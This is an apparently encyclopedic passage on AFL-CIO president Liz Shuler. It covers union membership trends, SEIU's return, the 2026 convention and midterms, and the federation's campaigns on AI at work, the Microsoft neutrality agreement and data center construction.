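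The 2025 figures also need care. More than 400,000 of the four-year gain came in that year, but a government shutdown prevented BLS from collecting data in October, and the bureau warns that its estimates for the year are not strictly comparable with others. Labor Notes' *Unions Held the Line in 2025 Membership Numbers* argues that the figures in effect miss another 200,000 federal workers who lost or left their jobs late in the year. It also finds that the largest private-sector gain in representation was in construction, 84,000 workers, which it links to a boom in building data centers. Some of those workers probably joined because unionized contractors were hiring. That adds to membership, but most people would not call it an organizing victory, and the members may leave when the projects end.

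The center's contribution is even harder to establish. The AFL-CIO (2022) reported that in the center's first year, unions agreed to increase their funding for organizing, and a "Listening Project" drew on 50 organizing directors, academics, donors and others. The center was still recruiting in 2025, when the AFL-CIO's *Research Analyst* (2025) advertised a post in Washington or one of several Southern states. But the IBEW's June 2026 list of Shuler's accomplishments does not mention the center, and the organizing wins she named at the convention came through individual unions. There is little basis for crediting the center with any particular share of the million.

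### The service employees return

The AFL-CIO grew from 12.5 million workers to nearly 15 million, a much stronger gain than the national figures show. More than four-fifths of the increase came from the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which rejoined in 2025 with 2.1 million workers who already belonged to a union. Several smaller unions also joined.

The federation's total is now slightly larger than the BLS count of all union members in the country, including those in unions outside the federation. The two totals measure different things, since BLS surveys households and leaves out the self-employed, while unions report their own rolls, which may include retirees or people between jobs. Changes in the AFL-CIO's total are therefore a poor guide to how many workers have gained a union.

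SEIU's return still counts in Shuler's favor. SEIU was the largest of the unions that had left in 2005, and its return brought more money from dues, a larger political operation and less risk of affiliates and outsiders competing for the same workers. Her supporters had said she would be good at persuading union presidents to cooperate. It is less clear how much of the return was her doing, because SEIU had its own reasons, including a new president, April Verrett, and a hostile administration arriving in Washington.

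Verrett seconded Shuler's nomination in Minneapolis on June 7, 2026. The chair called several times for other candidates and none came forward, so Shuler and Redmond won second full terms unopposed.

Sources disagree about how long those terms are. Gruenberg writes that delegates elected the two for five years, and the other People's World report also mentions a "new five-year term". The School Leader's *Liz Shuler and Fred Redmond Reelected as President and Secretary-Treasurer*, from the school administrators' union, an AFL-CIO affiliate, gives them "another four years". The IBEW calls the convention "quadrennial", which fits the usual four-year term. Delegates also adopted a five-year agenda, described in The School Leader's *AFSA Delegates Help Shape AFL-CIO's Five Year Agenda*. Reporters may have confused the agenda with the term, or the federation may have lengthened the term to match.

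That agenda contains the new goal of two million more workers in five years. The yearly rate is four times that of the 2022 goal, but only about a quarter higher than the rate the federation says it has already achieved. If all two million were net growth, union density would rise to about 11.4 percent at today's employment, or less if employment keeps growing. Shuler called the number "the floor, not the ceiling". People's World, generally admiring in its coverage, asked what the affiliates would spend to reach it and how the federation would get them to spend it.

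### The 2026 midterms

Shuler gave the convention a second target, for the congressional elections that November. She said 14 million union members and their relatives had voted in the 2022 midterms, and she wanted 16 million to vote this time. The federation also planned to train 50,000 volunteers to protect voters' rights at polling places and on telephone hotlines.

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Shuler declared the victory "union-made". The AFL-CIO counted a record 639 union members elected to public office, according to Common Dreams' *'Blue Wave Was Union-Made'* (2026). Exit polls showed union households favoring Democrats by 21 percentage points, Gruenberg reported the next day. The margin was 22 points in the CNBC Voter Poll, up from 8 in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats widen lead among union households in midterm elections* (2026).

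None of this shows whether 16 million voted. The AFL-CIO said its volunteers had reached nearly 15 million voters since Labor Day, but some of those people surely stayed home. It also said that union voters were 15 percent of the electorate, a historic high. IAM District 70's *Working People Key in Driving Midterm Wins* put union members at 11 percent of the 2022 electorate, and members and their households together at 18 percent. The 15 percent is therefore a large increase if it counts members alone, but a decrease if it includes their households. CNBC's poll found that about one voter in six belonged to a union household, which makes it more likely that the figure includes households.

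Polling showed a swing toward Democrats, but EconoTimes notes that it could not separate the effect of union campaigning from everything else that moved voters. Democrats gained generally that year, so a comparison with similar voters outside unions would help isolate the unions' effect. Affiliates also did much of the work themselves. In Michigan, the United Auto Workers said its volunteers had knocked on 100,000 doors and made 500,000 calls.

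The result improved the PRO Act's chances in Congress, but President Trump can veto the bill. Several unions have pressed the Democrats to act anyway. Labor Notes' *Labor Mobilized for 'Many vs. Mighty' Midterms* (2026) reports that the United Electrical Workers, which is outside the AFL-CIO, put the bill on its list of demands. It also reports that the Machinists and the office employees' union called for a new Democratic leader in the Senate. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pass a pro-worker program and let Trump veto it, so that voters can choose a president in 2028 who would sign it.

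## Technology, artificial intelligence and the future of work

### The commission and the Technology Institute

Shuler was working on technology before artificial intelligence (AI) became a major political issue. In 2017 the AFL-CIO set up a Commission on the Future of Work and Unions to study how work was changing and how unions should respond. Trumka chaired it and Shuler was a member. Its 2019 report found that workers' bargaining power decides who gains from a new technology.

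If new software lets a warehouse ship the same number of boxes in a fifth less time, the owner could lay off a fifth of the staff, or keep everyone and raise pay or shorten shifts. Workers with a union contract are more likely to get the raise or the shorter shifts. This conclusion suits a union federation and simplifies the economics, since a shortage of workers can also raise pay and competition can pass the savings to customers. But it helps explain why Shuler talks about AI mainly as a question of who controls it.

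The commission also made proposals on job loss, the data employers collect about workers, and the algorithms they use to manage them. It called for a permanent body to work on these issues, which became the Technology Institute.

The institute opened in January 2021. Campbell (2021), in *AFL-CIO Launches Tech Unit To Navigate Changing Workplace*, attributes the launch to the federation. In an email, the AFL-CIO also wrote that "the AFL-CIO launched" it, as a think tank for the labor movement on biased algorithms, workers' privacy and retraining. But in a 2025 press release, the federation said that Shuler "created" it. When the institute opened, she was still secretary-treasurer, Trumka was president, and a commission he chaired had recommended the idea. She may well have done much of the work to set it up, and she spoke for it in public from the start, but the record does not support giving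 her sole credit.

Shuler also thought the AFL-CIO's technology institute would help with organizing. Mashable's *As Amazon Union Vote Starts, AFL-CIO's Tech Think Tank Considers Future* describes it as meant partly to help workers at companies like Amazon form unions. At the time, more than 5,800 workers at an Amazon warehouse in Alabama were about to vote on whether to unionize. "Now it's our turn to be a disruptor," Shuler said. The workers who voted that spring rejected the union by more than two to one.

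In December 2021, four months into her presidency, Shuler called the technology industry the labor movement's next frontier (Reuters, *U.S. labor movement's next frontier is the tech industry, AFL-CIO's Shuler says*, 2021). The share of American workers with union representation had fallen by 14.9 percentage points since 1979. Technology companies had grown large over the same period, mostly without unions, so the AFL-CIO would probably keep shrinking relative to the workforce if it stayed out of them.

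### The Senate forum and the Microsoft agreement

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited Shuler to a closed forum on AI with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other technology executives. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union and the head of a screenwriters' union also attended. Schumer said afterward that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should help regulate AI. The show of hands did not commit anyone to a particular rule, and in 2026 Shuler was still complaining that Congress had not acted.

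On December 11, 2023, the AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced a partnership to give labor leaders and workers detailed information on AI trends, bring workers' views into the development of the technology, and shape public policy on the skills of frontline workers (Microsoft, 2023). Shuler told Brady (2026), in *Can unions power the AI economy?*, that the deal came about after she met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and they found common priorities.

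The agreement also included a framework for employer neutrality, meaning that an employer does not campaign against a union while its workers decide whether to join. If Portland General Electric had been neutral in 1993, its clerical workers would not have had to sit through mandatory anti-union meetings. Neutrality removes the employer's most effective means of persuasion, but workers must still choose the union and then bargain for a contract.

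Smith said Microsoft's neutrality pledge also covered employees of its suppliers, according to *Microsoft, AFL-CIO reach deal on AI, labor neutrality* (Shepardson, 2023). The CHRO Association, which represents corporate heads of personnel, called it perhaps the broadest such pledge by a major American company. The association also thought it might spare Microsoft labor trouble as the company tried to lead in AI. GeekWire saw the deal as part of a campaign to set Microsoft apart from its rivals. Shuler also contrasted Microsoft with other technology companies, which she said had fought unions, in *Microsoft Will Be Neutral if Workers Try to Unionize in AI Era* (Smith, 2023).

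The agreement's results are much harder to assess. Social Europe noted a month later that little was known of the terms beyond the press release, so outsiders could not tell how the two sides would settle a dispute. Workers have since formed unions at Microsoft, including about 600 game testers at its subsidiary Activision who joined the Communications Workers in March 2024. But that union had negotiated its own neutrality agreement with Microsoft in 2022. The AFL-CIO deal built on that earlier agreement, so the game workers' victories are poor evidence that Shuler's deal has worked.

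Shuler told Brady in June 2026 that the AFL-CIO and Microsoft now cooperate on training and on policies for responsible AI. A product that Microsoft had changed or dropped because workers objected would be better evidence of labor's influence on the company. The partnership carries some risk for the AFL-CIO because it is asking lawmakers to regulate its partner's industry, though nothing in the announced terms stops it from doing so.

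### The Workers First principles

With Congress inactive, the AFL-CIO launched a task force of its state federations in the summer of 2025 to push for state AI laws. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, and Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, co-chaired the task force. In October the national federation added the Workers First Initiative on AI, a set of principles with a program to educate and mobilize union members.

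Gonzalez said in the launch release that unregulated AI poses "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". Shuler was more restrained in her statement and looked forward to "human-centered innovation" in workplaces.

The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out eight principles. The federation rarely specifies whether a demand belongs in a union contract or a law, so the division here between contract and legislative demands is approximate.

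| Principle | Asked of employers and developers | Asked of lawmakers and public agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Labor rights and bargaining | Negotiate over new technology; give notice before cutting jobs | Stop employers from using AI to block unions; support and retrain displaced workers |
| Guardrails at work | Get workers' consent before collecting data; let them appeal automated decisions to a human; test systems before and during use | Protect workers who report harm or misuse |
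| Copyright | Get consent and pay before training AI on creative work | Protect creative workers' and athletes' work, voices and likenesses |
| Training | Run programs jointly with unions | Favor registered apprenticeships over quick courses |
| Worker voice in research | Consult the people who will use a system | Require union involvement in publicly funded AI research |
| Transparency and accountability | Explain decisions; let workers override AI on professional grounds | Make companies liable for harm, with large penalties |
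| Government purchasing | Sell agencies systems that are safe and respect workers' rights | Negotiate with public employees' unions before adopting AI tools |
| Civil rights and democracy | Do not use systems that exclude people by race, gender, age or disability | Ban such uses; punish the use of AI to undermine elections |

Some of these principles would directly change people's daily work. A nurse could overrule a system's recommendation without fear of punishment, and a driver fired by an algorithm could appeal to a person. The bargaining principle goes further, because it would let workers negotiate whether and how an employer adopts a system. But only about one in ten workers belongs to a union, and the rest could not bargain collectively over AI, so they depend on the laws.

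According to the launch release, all 50 states had introduced AI measures and about 40 had passed some, but that count includes AI laws of every kind, not just those that protect workers. In California, Gonzalez's federation backed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in October 2025.

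### "The single biggest threat"

Shuler was using stronger language by April 28, 2026, when she called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime" at the National Press Club in Washington. She denied that workers were against technology. "What we are is anti-greed," she said, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. In her view, AI should help people do their jobs, not replace them.

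She relied partly on an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers. About half said their employers already used AI, and 95 percent thought a human should make decisions on hiring, firing and pay. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) adds that 94 percent wanted employers to tell them if AI was monitoring them, but only 7 percent said an employer had told them. Shuler called this "a 10-to-1 gap". The comparison exaggerates employers' secrecy, since some of the other 93 percent presumably weren't monitored by AI. The 95 percent support for human decisions is more convincing, although people readily agree to safeguards when they aren't asked what they would give up for them.

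Her most serious examples involved workers' deaths. According to the Press Club, she said an algorithm had refused to reassign an Amazon worker with back pain, who then died on the job, and that managers told colleagues to work around the body. In Broadband Breakfast's report, a worker felt ill and died after an AI system ordered them to keep working or risk losing the job. The two reports may describe the same case. Neither includes the employer's response or medical evidence, so they show what Shuler fears from automated management but do not establish that AI caused a death.

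Shuler blamed both parties for the lack of rules: "We have so much potential with legislation, but no one has the will." The AFL-CIO's agenda includes two federal bills. The PRO Act, which has not become law, would affect AI only indirectly, by giving more workers a union to bargain over its use. The NO FAKES Act would protect people against unauthorized digital copies of their voices and likenesses, a particular concern for actors and musicians. Senators introduced it in 2024 and again in April 2025, and the federation still listed it among its tools in June 2026.

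Broadband Breakfast's coverage of the speech also mentioned, as background, a bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley that would require the Labor Department to publish quarterly figures on layoffs and hiring tied to AI. The article did not say that Shuler endorsed the bill.

Meanwhile, the Technology Institute was working on broader federal legislation. It helped lead a letter from 40 organizations, later joined by two more, asking Congress to put workers at the center of any AI law, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The same partners then began a series of policy briefs, first on unemployment insurance and then on bargaining, the subject of the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*.

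In June the convention that re-elected Shuler turned the 2025 principles into a campaign. AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026) sets three objectives: worker-centered AI laws in every state, a stronger safety net funded jointly by government, employers and technology companies, and a role for workers at every stage of innovation. It says elected leaders must choose between working people and "Big Tech's drive to maximize profits". Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that delegates passed the resolution easily.

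A Senate bill from that September would fund something like the safety net. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, lists Weingarten and the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, among the bill's supporters. Weingarten said the bill would use a tax on large technology companies to help workers and communities through the transition. TIME named Shuler to its 2026 list of influential people in AI.

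### Jobs, growth and competition with China

Many economists expect AI to change more jobs than it replaces. In 2025 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated that a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, and concluded that most of those jobs would change rather than disappear. Most jobs involve several tasks, so software that writes a hospital's routine letters does not replace a clerk who also calms patients, and the clerk may even handle more patients. The ILO's forecast is more than a year old, and AI has improved quickly since.

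Shuler's main statistic fits this view better than her rhetoric does. She cited a Goldman Sachs report from March 2026 estimating that AI could displace about 7 percent of American workers over ten years, and compared them to the population of Pennsylvania. Seven percent is roughly 11 million people, a little less than the state's 13 million. The other 93 percent would remain in work that AI may change but not eliminate. Over a decade, the displacement would average about a million people a year, while American employers already lay off or fire more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. Comparing it with current layoffs somewhat understates the harm, because most people who lose a job now can look for a similar one, while those whose occupation shrinks may not be able to.

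Some of the people building AI have made much larger predictions. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, cites a 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 20 percent, though Amodei was speaking of entry-level jobs. OpenAI's Sam Altman has slightly softened similar forecasts. Mills Rodrigo adds that employers are already citing AI to justify cutting labor costs, whether or not it can do the work.

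Much of Shuler's case holds even if the optimists are right about the number of jobs, because her examples mostly concern people who keep working but under closer surveillance, faster quotas or automated decisions. If AI changes most jobs, more workers have a reason to want a say in those changes. Calling AI the "biggest threat of our lifetime" is harder to defend on those grounds, since it invites comparison with the loss of factory jobs to trade, which Shuler describes as a disaster for the workers left behind.

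President Trump rejects Shuler's premise. Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), published before the midterms, presented her April remarks alongside his position, reporting that he has dismissed such warnings as a hoax and argues that the country needs AI for growth and to compete with China. According to this argument, American companies will move more slowly and may lose their lead if they must negotiate over AI systems, test them and pay for training data while Chinese companies do not.

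Shuler calls the choice between competitiveness and workers' rights a "false choice". She argues that technology strengthens an economy only if the gains reach most people, and that the people who do a job know best where a new tool will fail. She told Brady that companies could impose Silicon Valley's will on the economy or "get workers in the lab". Her argument is good for rules on using AI at work, because a system that nurses trust and can correct will probably be more useful than one they work around. It is weaker for rules that raise the cost of building AI. Paying for every copyrighted work in a training set may be fair to writers and musicians, but better advice from workers would not offset the expense to developers.

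### The data center question

The unions agree much more on guardrails than on data centers, which house the computers that run AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a moratorium on building data centers. At the Minneapolis convention, Lynch and other union leaders told Axios they did not want one. Lynch argued that hospitals and universities need the centers too, and that companies can build them responsibly.

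The building trades have a more immediate reason, because construction workers can earn good hourly pay but often lack steady work. In June 2026, private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, was nearly 8 percent lower than a year earlier. Data center spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July, and Mills Rodrigo reports that it accounted for all the month's growth in nonresidential construction. IBEW Local 26, a Northern Virginia branch of Shuler's union, has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. In March, North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI, and in April it announced a labor agreement for a large data center campus in Michigan.

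A moratorium would immediately take these jobs from identifiable members. Any jobs it saved from AI would be spread across many unions and the much larger number of workers who don't belong to one. It might not save many, since employers could keep using existing systems and developers could build abroad. The AFL-CIO can therefore consistently support both strict rules on AI at work and the construction of data centers. But about seven in ten Americans oppose data centers near them, and the federation gave up a popular cause and some leverage over the companies by rejecting a moratorium.

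Not every affiliate accepts the bargain. In August, an official of Local 26 defended data centers in the New York Times. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees, replied in the Guardian that labor should unite to oppose their construction because of the technology they make possible. Union leaders who embrace AI also face complaints from their own members, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026). Weingarten's union trains teachers with money and help from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. She too declined to support a national moratorium, although she had appeared with Sanders when he presented the bill.

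The split reached Congress in the autumn with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The bill sets deadlines for federal reviews of power plants and other projects and limits lawsuits against them, according to the International Brotherhood of Boilermakers' *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026), which urged members to support it. Johnson's *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (2026) lists National Nurses United, the flight attendants' union and several public employees' unions among the opponents. Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' president and a potential rival to Shuler in 2019, wrote that the bill's biggest supporters included the AI lobby.

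The Senate passed the permitting reform bill by 62 votes to 33 and the House approved it on December 1, which Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, describes as a major boost for data centers. Most Democrats voted against the bill and the building trades applauded it, according to McIntosh (2026), in *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform*. In a June resolution, the AFL-CIO had demanded permitting reform that would deliver projects faster, provided it favored good union jobs and kept energy affordable and sustainable.
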